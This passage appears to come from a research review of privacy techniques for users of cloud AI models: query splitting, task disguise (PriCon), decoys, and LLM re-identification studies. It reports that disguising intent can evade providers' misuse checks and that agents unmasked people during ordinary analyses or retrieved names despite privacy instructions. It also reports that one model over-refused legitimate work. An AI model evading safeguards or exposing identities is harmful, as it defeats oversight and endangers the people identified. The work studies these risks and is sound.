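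Real sub-queries overlap, so the list would shrink more slowly. It would still shrink, because GTKA rewards its generator when the answers help with the private question. The generator therefore learns to write sub-queries that all bear on that question. Nine questions about unrelated subjects would hide the private question much better, but their answers would be useless to the integrator. Secret shares avoid this conflict because they don't have to be informative.

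The links between questions can also reveal something that no single question contains. In an example from Gurung and colleagues, an agent searched the web twice for the growth in traffic at a company called Lee's Market in 2020. It then found the figure, 15%, in a private document and used it in a search about something else. An observer who saw the agent stop searching for the figure and then use 15% in another search could conclude that traffic had grown by 15%. GTKA avoids this particular leak by writing all its sub-queries before it receives any replies, so it can't ask a follow-up question when a reply is unhelpful.

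### Sending the pieces to different providers

In their introduction, Yao and colleagues describe sending the sub-queries to several cloud models, but they tested only one provider and left the rest to future work. Their attacker always read all the sub-queries. Gurung and colleagues did not test an observer who saw only some of them either, so neither study shows how much a provider would learn from three sub-queries out of nine.

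*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measurements. The observer sees only which websites a research agent visits, as an internet provider might, and a language model guesses the user's request from that list. Another model scores how well the guess matches the purpose of the real request, from 0 to 1. The test had 20 requests, and agents visited about 70 sites for each.

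| Share of sites visible | Roughly how many sites | Match with the user's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 14 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.61 |
| 2% | 1 or 2 | 0.35 |

By this measure, an observer who missed four fifths of the sites learned almost as much as one who saw them all, so dividing the traffic among five observers would have hidden little from each of them. A stricter score for overall similarity fell further, from 0.42 to 0.30, so the observer did lose some detail.

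GTKA's sub-queries may divide better than this, because they cover different parts of a mechanism, while seventy websites on one topic repeat each other. But each sub-query is a complete sentence, which reveals much more than a website's name. The cartilage example suggests that the benefit would be uneven. A provider that received only the sub-query about entering the nucleus would learn little, because a great many proteins do that. The provider that received the one about protein breakdown would have Wnt and β-catenin in its own reply, though it couldn't be sure the user cared about them.

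Spreading the sub-queries assumes, as secret sharing does, that the parties keep their records apart. *P²RAG* (2026), a system that splits a searchable database between two servers, gives the usual reasons to expect this. Collusion may be illegal, too expensive or against the companies' interests, and thieves who break into separate systems may have no way to coordinate. These reasons apply fairly well to rival AI companies, but the records can end up together without collusion. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) points out that providers may log prompts, keep them, or hand them over in legal proceedings, and a court could order several providers to do so in the same case.

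Whoever held the combined records would still have to find the nine sub-queries that belong together. This is easy if the user's name or payment details are on every account. Anonymous accounts make it harder, but the content of the sub-queries may still link them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues removed the identifying data from real conversations and grouped them by similarity of content. On a scale where 1 means that each person's conversations are all grouped together and separated from everyone else's, their groupings scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines.

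They also tried to match anonymous conversations to known users. With the false-match rate for unknown users set at 10%, they correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of users in a much larger collection of general chats. Rewriting the text to disguise the author's style made little difference. GTKA's sub-queries are short and machine-written, so these rates do not apply to them directly. But nine questions about one mechanism, sent within a few seconds of each other, would be much easier to group than conversations months apart. Anyone who grouped them could read the whole set, as Yao and colleagues' attacker could.

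Theft is a separate risk, and spreading the sub-queries across providers can increase it. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of a breach, independently of the others. With one provider, the chance that a thief gets all nine sub-queries is 5%. With three providers holding three each, the chance that thieves get all nine falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one provider loses its three rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the sub-queries were secret shares, the user could ignore the 14% risk, because a stolen share would reveal nothing on its own. With sub-queries, the harm depends on which three the thief gets.

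## PriCon: disguising what the task is

A cloud model can often help with a problem without knowing what it is about, because the same mathematics can apply to different problems, such as allocating medicines and allocating computer chips. PriCon, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses this to hide the purpose of a task. A local model replaces the user's task with a different one that has a matching solution, sends only the substitute to the cloud model, and translates the answer back.

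Ordinary sanitisation hides very little of a task's purpose. Wang and colleagues replaced the sensitive values in 100 tasks with placeholders and asked the cloud model what the user was trying to do. Its first guess was right 93–99% of the time, compared with 94–99% when it received the tasks in full.

The guesses covered both components of task intent: the context (the real-world setting) and the operation (what the user wants computed or decided). A user can ask PriCon to hide either component or both (joint protection).

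### From medical supplies to network routing

The main example is the health authority that has to share out scarce medical supplies among hospitals. PriCon can describe its task in several ways:

| Version | What the hospitals become | What the task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with values removed | Hospitals | Allocate limited medical supplies to minimise the harm from shortages |
| Abstract allocation problem | "Demand groups" | Allocate limited resources to minimise the harm from unmet requirements |
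| Computing story | Jobs that train AI models | Allocate limited computer chips to minimise the harm from unmet demand for computing |
| Shortest-path problem | Layers of a graph | Find the cheapest path from the start to an end point |
| Network-routing story | Layers of a communication network | Find the cheapest route from a source gateway to a destination gateway |

If the authority wants to hide only the context, PriCon turns the abstract allocation problem into the computing story and sends that to the cloud model. The story still reveals that the task is to allocate something scarce. To hide the operation as well, PriCon turns the allocation problem into a shortest-path problem and sends the network-routing story. Both mathematical versions stay on the user's device.

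Each type of supply has its own stock, so PriCon can treat each as a separate problem. For one type, the authority wants to minimise

*w*₁ℓ₁(*d*₁ − *x*₁) + *w*₂ℓ₂(*d*₂ − *x*₂) + … + *w*_Hℓ_H(*d*_H − *x*_H),

where each *x*ₕ is a whole number from 0 to *d*ₕ, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_H ≤ *B*. There are *H* hospitals and *B* units in stock. Hospital *h* needs *d*ₕ units and receives *x*ₕ. Its priority weight is *w*ₕ, and the function ℓₕ converts its shortage into a measure of harm.

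Suppose there are two hospitals, A with a weight of 2 and B with a weight of 1. Each needs two crates of a medicine, and the authority has three. If harm is the square of the shortage, the four best allocations are:

| Crates for A | Crates for B | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 × 0² + 1 × 1² = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 1² + 1 × 0² = 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 × 0² + 1 × 2² = 4 |

The other four possibilities cost at least 6, so A should get two crates and B one.

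To solve the same problem as a path, imagine a map on which each point shows how many crates the authority has handed out so far. The path starts at 0. The first step serves hospital A. Giving it no crates leads to point 0 and costs 8, giving it one leads to point 1 and costs 2, and giving it two leads to point 2 and costs nothing. The second step serves hospital B, where giving no crates costs 4, one costs 1 and two cost nothing. The map has no point beyond 3, because the stock would have run out. These are the cheapest paths to each end point:

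| Total handed out | Cheapest path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| 1 | 0 → 1 → 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 → 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 0 → 2 → 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The cheapest path overall is 0 → 2 → 3. The total rises by two and then by one, which again means two crates for A and one for B.

In the network-routing story, the points become network states and the steps become links with transmission costs. The cloud model doesn't receive the numbers, so it returns a method: go through the network layer by layer, record the lowest-cost path to each state, and trace the best route back from the end. The local model fills in the real numbers and converts the resulting route into an allocation, using a list of correspondences that never leaves the device.

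Before each message goes out, a local reviewer checks whether it contains sensitive values, whether a reader could infer the intent, and whether the local model can translate the answer back. If the method fails when the local model runs it, PriCon asks the cloud model for help while keeping to the same story. For example, it might ask for more detail on one step of the routing procedure, without mentioning hospitals or the actual error.

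PriCon also stores successful disguises to reuse on later tasks with a similar mathematical structure. For some demanding tasks, this cut the number of exchanges with the cloud model to about a fifth. However, a provider that worked out one disguise might recognise it in other requests from that user.

### How much work the disguise leaves for the cloud model

A second example, a logic puzzle about five people who live on different floors and have different pets and jobs, raises the question of how much the cloud model contributes. To hide only the context, PriCon turns the people into friends with different neighbourhoods, snacks and hobbies. To hide the operation too, it describes a board of cooking steps, where each card stands for a partial answer to the puzzle. The cloud model has to find a sequence of cards that leads to a finished meal.

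In the disguised request, all invalid combinations have already been removed from the board. Only the local side knows the puzzle's clues, so it has to work out which partial answers break them, and this is much of the work of solving the puzzle. The cloud model only has to describe a standard path-search method. Similarly, recognising that an allocation problem can become a shortest-path problem takes more insight than solving the shortest-path problem.

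Wang and colleagues included only tasks that all three of their local models had failed to solve alone. They did not test whether those models could solve these tasks after reformulating them without help from the cloud, so it is unclear how much of PriCon's success comes from the cloud model and how much from the reformulation.

### Hiding a request among decoys

An older way to hide a purpose is to send the real request with fake ones, called *decoys*. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a browser extension that does this for web searches. It sends invented searches in the user's name so that the search engine cannot distinguish them from the real ones.

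Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, found that this method was weak because people often search for several related things in a row, while the extension picked its fake searches at random. They grouped searches by meaning and assumed that the largest group was real. In logs of 79 and 131 searches, every search in that group was real, but the group contained only 15% and 25% of the user's searches. In a log of 600, only 12.5% of the group was real, because the fake searches had begun to form their own groups.

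Language models can write more convincing decoys. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a home assistant with a component called PrivShield. A request at 9 pm to turn on the television, followed by one at 10 pm to check the locks, would reveal when someone goes to bed. PrivShield therefore has a local model reword each command, mix it with unrelated household commands and number them all. The cloud model answers every command, and the device uses the numbers to keep only the answer to the real one. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the real command, it succeeded less often when there were more decoys or when a stronger local model had written them.

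*GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the real request vaguer and adds equally vague decoys, usually sending about five requests in all. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, with a third model to settle disagreements, found the real request 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for random guessing. However, the privacy score in another test on the same kind of legal questions implies a success rate of only 10.5%, half that of random guessing, so these figures need some caution. A classifier trained on the requests' lengths and response times found the real one 24.6% of the time. The paper does not test an attacker trained on the wording or meaning of the requests, or one that compares requests from different sessions.

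In *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), many users share the cost of decoys. One example is a request for recommended restaurants in Britain, where the user wants to hide the place. The system works like this:

1. The user's device encrypts "Britain" so that only the cloud provider can read it, and lists other places that would make sense in the request.
2. An intermediary, called the noise sampler, groups this request with others that ask for restaurant recommendations. It can read the general request but not the encrypted place. It adds requests with other places, shuffles them all and forwards them.
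3. The provider answers every request without knowing which are real or who sent them. It scrambles the answers so that only the user who asked can read them.

Mai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate real requests from decoys. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time when the decoys combined details at random, but at most 63% of the time when a small model first filtered out implausible combinations. Sharing the decoys among users made them up to 5.6 times cheaper than giving each user a separate set. But the method assumes that the intermediary and the provider don't work together, and it hides only details such as the place, so both companies can still see that somebody wants a restaurant.

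With any of these methods, the real request or a reworded version of it still reaches the provider. An attacker who knows that one request in six is real can guess which one a sixth of the time, and more often if the decoys are unconvincing. Each extra decoy also costs money, because the cloud model has to answer it.

### The test on 100 tasks

Wang and colleagues compared PriCon with PrivShield's decoy method on ten kinds of task, including logic puzzles, budgets, financial models and programming. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was the cloud model, and they tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash in turn as the local model. After each exchange, DeepSeek-V4 Pro read the full transcript and guessed the task's context and operation. The table gives the range across the three local models and counts only first guesses.

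| Protection | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Rounds with the cloud model | Cloud tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–98% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.49–0.65 million |
| Sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.34–0.39 million |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 7.8–9.0 | 2.5–2.9 million |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 35.9–39.8 | 11.4–12.7 million |
| PriCon, context hidden | 0% | 31–59% | 5.6–7.1 | 2.0 million |
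| PriCon, both hidden | 0% | 0% | 6.6–7.2 | 2.3–2.5 million |

PriCon with both components hidden used about as many cloud tokens as five decoys and gave much better protection. It still used roughly four to five times as many tokens as sending the task directly. The comparison may overstate how many tokens decoys need, because Huang and colleagues put the real command and its decoys in a single message, which should not take 36 rounds.

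Hiding only the context left the operation easy to guess. With two of the three local models, the cloud model guessed the operation more often from a false story (59% and 56%) than from the abstract mathematics (48%). Hiding only the context is acceptable if the operation is not secret, but it would give little protection to a user trying to hide a plan.

Every method solved 100% of the tasks, so PriCon did not lower the success rate on this test. But the tasks were easy for the cloud model, so we can't tell from these results whether a disguise would reduce quality on harder work.

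The zeros are also less certain than they look. One is rounded down from about 0.2%, because the cloud model correctly guessed the operation in a few parts of the office-planning tasks. Even a method that revealed the intent 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no correct guesses in 100 independent tasks. These tasks were not fully independent, since they came from only ten families.

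### Whether the guesser knew about the disguise

The result depends heavily on how well the guesser was prepared to recognize a disguised task. Wang and colleagues do not say that they told DeepSeek-V4 Pro about the disguise or trained it to see through one, and they don't publish the instructions they gave it. A model that takes a routing problem at face value has no reason to guess that the original task involved hospitals.

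The decoy results suggest that the guesser did not know that only one request was real. With five decoys, the transcript contained six requests, so a guesser that knew this could have named the contexts of any five and included the right one 83% of the time. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's five guesses included it only 32–38% of the time. Rewording may have made the real request harder to recognise, but probably not enough to explain the gap, because the guesser named the context 93–96% of the time when only the values were missing.

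The decoy studies used better-informed attackers, which is sensible because a provider can read published papers. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 that only one command was real and that commands written by people might differ from those written by machines. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the provider knows the whole method, including the instructions given to the local model. Mai and colleagues trained their attackers on examples.

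A provider that knew about PriCon could ignore the story, turn its gateways and links back into points and steps, and ask which real problems have that structure. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by sending the mathematics without a story. When both the context and the operation were meant to be hidden, the first guess was right only 1–3% of the time for the context and 1–2% for the operation. So the mathematical step gave strong protection on its own, at least against this guesser.

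Some results were worse than that average. With GPT-4o-mini as the local model, the cloud model correctly named the context of logic puzzles from the mathematics alone 16% of the time, and included it among its five guesses 36% of the time. The full version of PriCon reduced both figures to zero, but much of that improvement could disappear if the provider knew that the stories were false.

A provider could make the guesser even stronger by running PriCon on thousands of tasks whose purpose it knew, then training the guesser to recover the original tasks from the disguised versions. The GTKA paper trained an attacker on GTKA's sub-queries in this way, but nobody has reported such a test for PriCon.

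The test also gave the guesser only the transcript. A real provider usually knows who holds the account and may have months of earlier requests. A health authority that suddenly wanted to route data through layered networks might attract attention. The provider might not work out the exact problem, but it could guess better by combining the account, the date and the structure of the task.

### Tasks that PriCon cannot disguise

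PriCon works best when the reasoning does not depend on the subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suitable for factual questions tied to their setting, such as the effects of a particular medicine. If the doctor in the earlier example asked whether lithium can damage the kidneys, a question about communication networks could not produce the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest looking up such facts in a local database. GTKA instead splits such questions into more general sub-queries.

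An unpublished proof like Buckmaster and Alpöge's would be hard to disguise for a different reason. Even if they had renamed every quantity in their equations, a model that knows the field would still have recognized their method. Finding a truly different but equivalent form of the problem might itself have been a research result. Wang and colleagues likewise say that complex tasks may have no alternative form that is easy to find and can be reliably translated back.

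The local model also needs considerable skill, and the test does not show that a model on an ordinary laptop has it. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three "local" models, runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user with that setup would hide the task from DeepSeek but reveal all of it to OpenAI. The experiment shows that a cheaper model can write the disguises, but not that the user can keep the original task private in the process.

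### Hidden intent and checks for misuse

Hiding the purpose of a request can also hide a harmful purpose from the provider's safeguards. One reply is that providers could run safety checks without reading their customers' data.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that some safety checks can work on encrypted data. It presents SealCall, a system that checks actions an AI agent is about to take, such as sending an email. Software that the user trusts turns the action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. An outside safety company compares it with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted scores. The user's software decrypts the scores and decides whether to allow the action. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it caught every unsafe action with no false alarms.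 Each encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds.

SealCall is designed to protect users from their own agents' mistakes and from prompt injection. SealCall cannot protect a provider from a user who means harm, because the user's software makes the final decision.

AI companies have taken a different approach, using automated checks that limit what their staff can see. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep sessions with its most capable models for 30 days for safety review, which angered some business customers, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*. OpenAI responded in August with Private Safety Processing, automated software that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and reports only the type of activity, without showing the text to staff. OpenAI looks at several requests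 together because harmful intent may not be visible in any single one, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In November, Anthropic began a public test of its own system for detecting misuse without retaining data, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

These systems could reduce some customers' need to hide their work, because fewer people at the provider could read it. But the software can assess a request only if it can recognise the request's purpose, which PriCon disguises. A check on the real task would have to run before the local model disguises it, on a system that both the user and the provider trust. Neither PriCon nor the companies' new safeguards include such a check.

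## What models infer from sanitised text: the InferLink experiments and donated ChatGPT histories

The PriCon experiments measured what a cloud model could guess about a disguised task. The same messages may also reveal who sent them. In *attribute inference*, a reader guesses traits such as age or country from text that does not state them. In *re-identification*, the reader links the text to a named person. Sanitisation removes the names and numbers that reveal this information directly, but a reader can still infer it by combining the details that remain. Several studies from 2026 measured how well language models do this.

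### Film ratings and old searches

In 2006, Netflix published anonymous customers' film ratings for a programming contest, and two researchers later showed that a few ratings known from elsewhere were enough to find a person's record. AOL published search histories that year under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon tracked down one of the searchers. Both attacks took skill and time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to AI agents.

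For the Netflix test, the researchers picked 1,000 customers at random and showed an agent all their ratings under anonymous numbers. The agent also received a few ratings by one of these customers, as if from a public profile, and had to find the matching record. To make this harder, they changed about half the known ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The table compares the agents with the original statistical method from 2008.

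| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. With two ratings, the classical method improves to 60.2% if dates can differ by 21 days instead of 14, so GPT-5's lead was between 19 and 23 points. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates open where GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose one. Claude 4.5's results with two ratings also varied widely between samples. The agents needed only a plain description of the task, while the classical method needed a formula designed for it. But the test was easier than a real attack because the right record was always among the 1,000.

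In the AOL test, Ko and colleagues discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access read each history and looked for a person who fitted it, without a list of candidates. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case, the searches concerned a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few venues. Only one person fitted all of these clues, though many fitted each one.

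The researchers picked histories rich in clues, so ten out of 40 can't be taken as the rate for AOL users in general. They also had no list of true identities, so they could check only that the public evidence agreed with the searches. The result still matters for anyone with a long record at one company, because attaching a name to a history also attaches it to any searches about illness, debt and legal trouble.

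### InferLink: identifying someone during an ordinary task

Old data sets can't show which conditions make identification more likely. Ko and colleagues therefore built InferLink, a set of invented cases. Each case has two tables of ten people, one identified and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share three broad details, which make them comparable, and two rare ones, which narrow the search. The cases vary in three ways:

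- **Type of clue:** personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds; places and times, such as visits to a restricted area; or a mixture.
- **Framing:** the user asks for an ordinary analysis or asks the agent to identify somebody.
- **Prior knowledge:** a user who wants an identification either names a target or does not.

For example, a shop has purchase records under customer numbers and a separate table of anonymous reviewers. The same data come with one of three requests. The ordinary request is to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more in the long run. Another is to find any customer who appears in both tables. The third is to find the anonymous record that belongs to a given customer number.

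The next table averages the results over the three types of clue. "Usefulness" runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the agent completed the task. The arrows show what changed when the researchers added a privacy instruction.

| Request | Model | Person identified | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
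| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Identify anyone | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| Identify anyone | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Identify anyone | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Identify a named target | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Identify a named target | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Identify a named target | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

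Picking one person at random from each table would give the right pair 1% of the time. Claude 4.5 found the right pair in 77% of the ordinary analyses without being asked who the anonymous people were.

Safeguards that refuse requests to unmask people don't apply here because the ordinary analyses include no such request, and the models refused none of them. A model might also write a person's identity into the transcript while doing its work, where anyone who read the transcript later would find it. This makes it less reassuring to call a provider honest-but-curious, a term that suggests somebody would have to choose to study the stored messages.

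However, these cases make identification easier, because the tasks require both tables and each lists only ten people. A request from a split system rarely arrives with a table of named people for comparison, so the 77% measures how readily a model links records placed side by side, not how often it would identify a user.

Refusals made the type of clue seem to matter more than it did. When the user named a target, GPT-5 identified 95% of people from personal habits but only 65% from places and times. It refused a quarter of the place-and-time cases, perhaps because tracking a named person's movements looks like surveillance. When the user named no one, GPT-5 refused none of the place-and-time cases and solved 90% of them.

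The privacy instruction prohibited the agents from linking the two tables and required them to refuse requests to identify a particular person. It reduced GPT-5's usefulness by between 0.05 and 0.10. Claude 4.5's usefulness fell little on the ordinary analyses, but by more than half when the user named a target, because it also refused legitimate comparisons. In a split system, such an instruction would guard only against accidental identification, because a provider that wanted to identify its users could run another model over the same messages without the instruction.

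### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

InferLink uses invented people and arranges its clues in columns, whereas *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines real conversations. The Rutgers University researchers collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education or daily habits. Half of the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

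The researchers then had Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, label as unsafe any message in which the user directly stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. After removing those messages and the shortest histories, they had 1,057 users. The same model then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

They report the results as *F1 scores*, which combine two measures. *Precision* is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group. *Recall* is the share of the group that the model finds. Then

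F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

When the model guessed that a user lived in Pakistan, it was right 98% of the time, but it identified only 53% of the users who lived there. F1 combines these two rates, and for Pakistan it was 2 × 0.98 × 0.53 ÷ (0.98 + 0.53) = 0.69. A model can't get a high F1 by using a label only when it is certain, or by giving the label to everybody. The scores below are averages across groups, weighted by group size.

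| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simple trained classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score is the most striking, but some of it may come from clues that a good sanitiser would remove. The filter did not look for places, so a message about prices in Lagos could have stayed in. The paper's introduction mentions removing names of places and organisations, but its methods section uses name detection only to study what people disclose. Language also revealed many users' countries, since the Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese. For age, the language model barely beat the simple classifier.

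When the model correctly identified a user's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history, the smallest portion tested and about fifty messages for a history of average length. Age took much more text, with a median of 70%. The speed for gender is partly misleading, because a model that defaults to "man" until the text indicates otherwise will be right about every man from the first message without any evidence. The model did need more text for women, an average of 36.7% of the history compared with 21.1% for men.

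### Whom the model gets wrong

The model gave a short reason for each guess. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of these and found four stereotypes:

- It took questions about software, Linux or finance as signs of a man. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men.
- It took technical skill as a sign of living in the West, which moved Nigerian and Pakistani professionals to the United States or Britain.
- It took fluent English without local slang or currency as American.
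- It took modern interests as signs of youth. It recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, including people who discussed 3D modelling.

In 124 cases the model named a country outside the study, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or Britain.

Wrong guesses can harm people even though they don't reveal the truth, because a company can act on a profile whether or not it is right. If an advertising system used such guesses to decide who sees offers of jobs, credit or housing, a woman mistaken for a man because she programs could miss offers meant for women, and a Nigerian engineer mistaken for an American could see offers available only in America. They would not know why, and could not correct a profile they had never seen. Zaman and Garimella point out that data protection law gives people rights over the data they supply but much weaker ones over what a company infers.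 People also can't rely on the errors to protect their privacy, because the errors are regular enough that a provider that knew its model mistook programmers for men could correct for it.

Nobody has yet run the test on rewritten histories, so it is unclear how much of this a model could still infer in a split system. The provider in this study would have had the users' own words. If a local model rewrote every request in standard English, it would hide the Portuguese and the turns of phrase, but not the fact that someone asks about Linux every day. Rewriting could even strengthen the stereotypes, since the model took flawless English with no local detail as a sign that the user was American.

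Other records reveal as much as chats do. The researchers repeated the test with Google searches and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Guesses of age, education and voting preference were best when based on ChatGPT histories, guesses of gender and income when based on Google searches, and guesses of religion when based on YouTube searches. A user who hides a trait from a chat provider may already have revealed it to a search engine.

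### How clues add up

Country, gender and age do not identify anyone on their own, but they can when combined with a few other traits, as with the left-handed baker. The traits can come from different messages. Suppose a user in a country of 80 million sends four requests over a few months, and the local model has removed every name and number from them. The table again treats the traits as independent.

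| Request | What a reader could infer | Share of people | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a test on fractions for ten-year-olds" | Teaches at a primary school | 1 in 200 | 400,000 |
| "Plan a class outing to watch the fishing boats come in" | Lives on the coast | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| "Suggest gluten-free packed lunches for my son" | Has a son who can't eat gluten | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| "How should I store a cello in a cold house?" | Plays a string instrument | 1 in 50 | 4 |

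Each request alone leaves at least 400,000 people who could be the user. A check that looks at one message at a time would pass all four requests, but together they leave only about four people. Working out whether the user is a man or a woman would leave two.

The calculation also assumes that every inference is right. If each is right 80% of the time, all four are right only 41% of the time, and otherwise the reader is searching among the wrong people. Even so, a few precise facts can identify someone. An American calculation from 2000 found that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the population. A ZIP code with 9,000 residents has about 4,500 women, and 80 years contain about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so most of those women share theirs with no other woman in the ZIP code.

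In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) used census data to measure this risk in invented medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meetings. They counted a person as re-identified if an attacker's correct guesses matched fewer than about five people in the United States, so the teacher in the example would count. In texts without direct identifiers, the risk rose for every anonymiser they tried as the number of ordinary traits increased from three to five to nine. With nine traits, 60% of people were still identifiable after Presidio cleaned the text. The researchers chose people with unusual combinations of traits, so the average person would be safer.

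Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found the same effect in real comments about films. They split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per user, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums, and had models match the profiles. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were right, it correctly matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

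Identifying details can accumulate across chats in the same way. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a research group of at most 12 people. The agent combined details from separate sessions, including a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of some events. It then found matching public records and correctly named one member of the group. The other conversations did not contain enough information to name anybody. This is weaker evidence than the film test, but a provider could similarly combine months of sanitised requests from one account.

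### Agents that search the web, and models that remember

The most alarming results come from agents that can search the web. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account names. An agent then searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also ran an agent on anonymous interviews with 33 scientists about their research, and judged that it had identified nine of them.

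These people were easier to find than most. The forum users had chosen to publish their real identities, and the summaries kept the names of their employers and universities. The agent also had all their posts, which contain far more than a single rewritten request.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on shorter texts. They took 822 people who had given their names on a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had a model write an invented interview with each, using facts from the person's web pages. The interviews name no one, and human judges could not tell them from real interviews. The five best set-ups, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each identified about 48% of the speakers when they could search the web.

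Even without web access, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. The older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. An interview contains only about 800 words of answers, no more than a detailed request with a document attached, so a strong model might recognise a well-documented user without looking anything up.

The 822 had websites and had talked publicly about their work, like many researchers, founders and writers. Most people are not that well documented. When Wen and Li searched for the speakers in 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%, though the true rate may be higher because nobody knows who the others were. Marta, the imaginary baker in Kassel, would be much harder to recognise from memory than the 822.

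Models can also sort good guesses from bad. With six of the set-ups that could search, 18% to 45% of all the proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the model marked as highly confident. This makes large-scale use practical, because someone with thousands of transcripts could discard the doubtful names. The remaining errors can also harm people, because when the right person had appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it usually named a specific, unrelated person.

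Telling the models to respect privacy was again less effective than it first seemed. On 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had identified, the instruction reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the runs where a model withheld the name after being given the instruction, the model had already retrieved that name. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet its searches found the right person for 62% of the interviews. A provider that kept the search records would have the name even if the answer left it out.

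### What a single message reveals

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who reads one outgoing message, which is closer to the situation in a split system. The experiment used personal assistants that store records of their users' lives. The assistant received ten kinds of routine request, such as a hotel asking about a booking, and wrote a reply. Some of its records pointed to one sensitive fact about the user, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, which the task did not require. A second model then read only the reply and guessed the sensitive fact.

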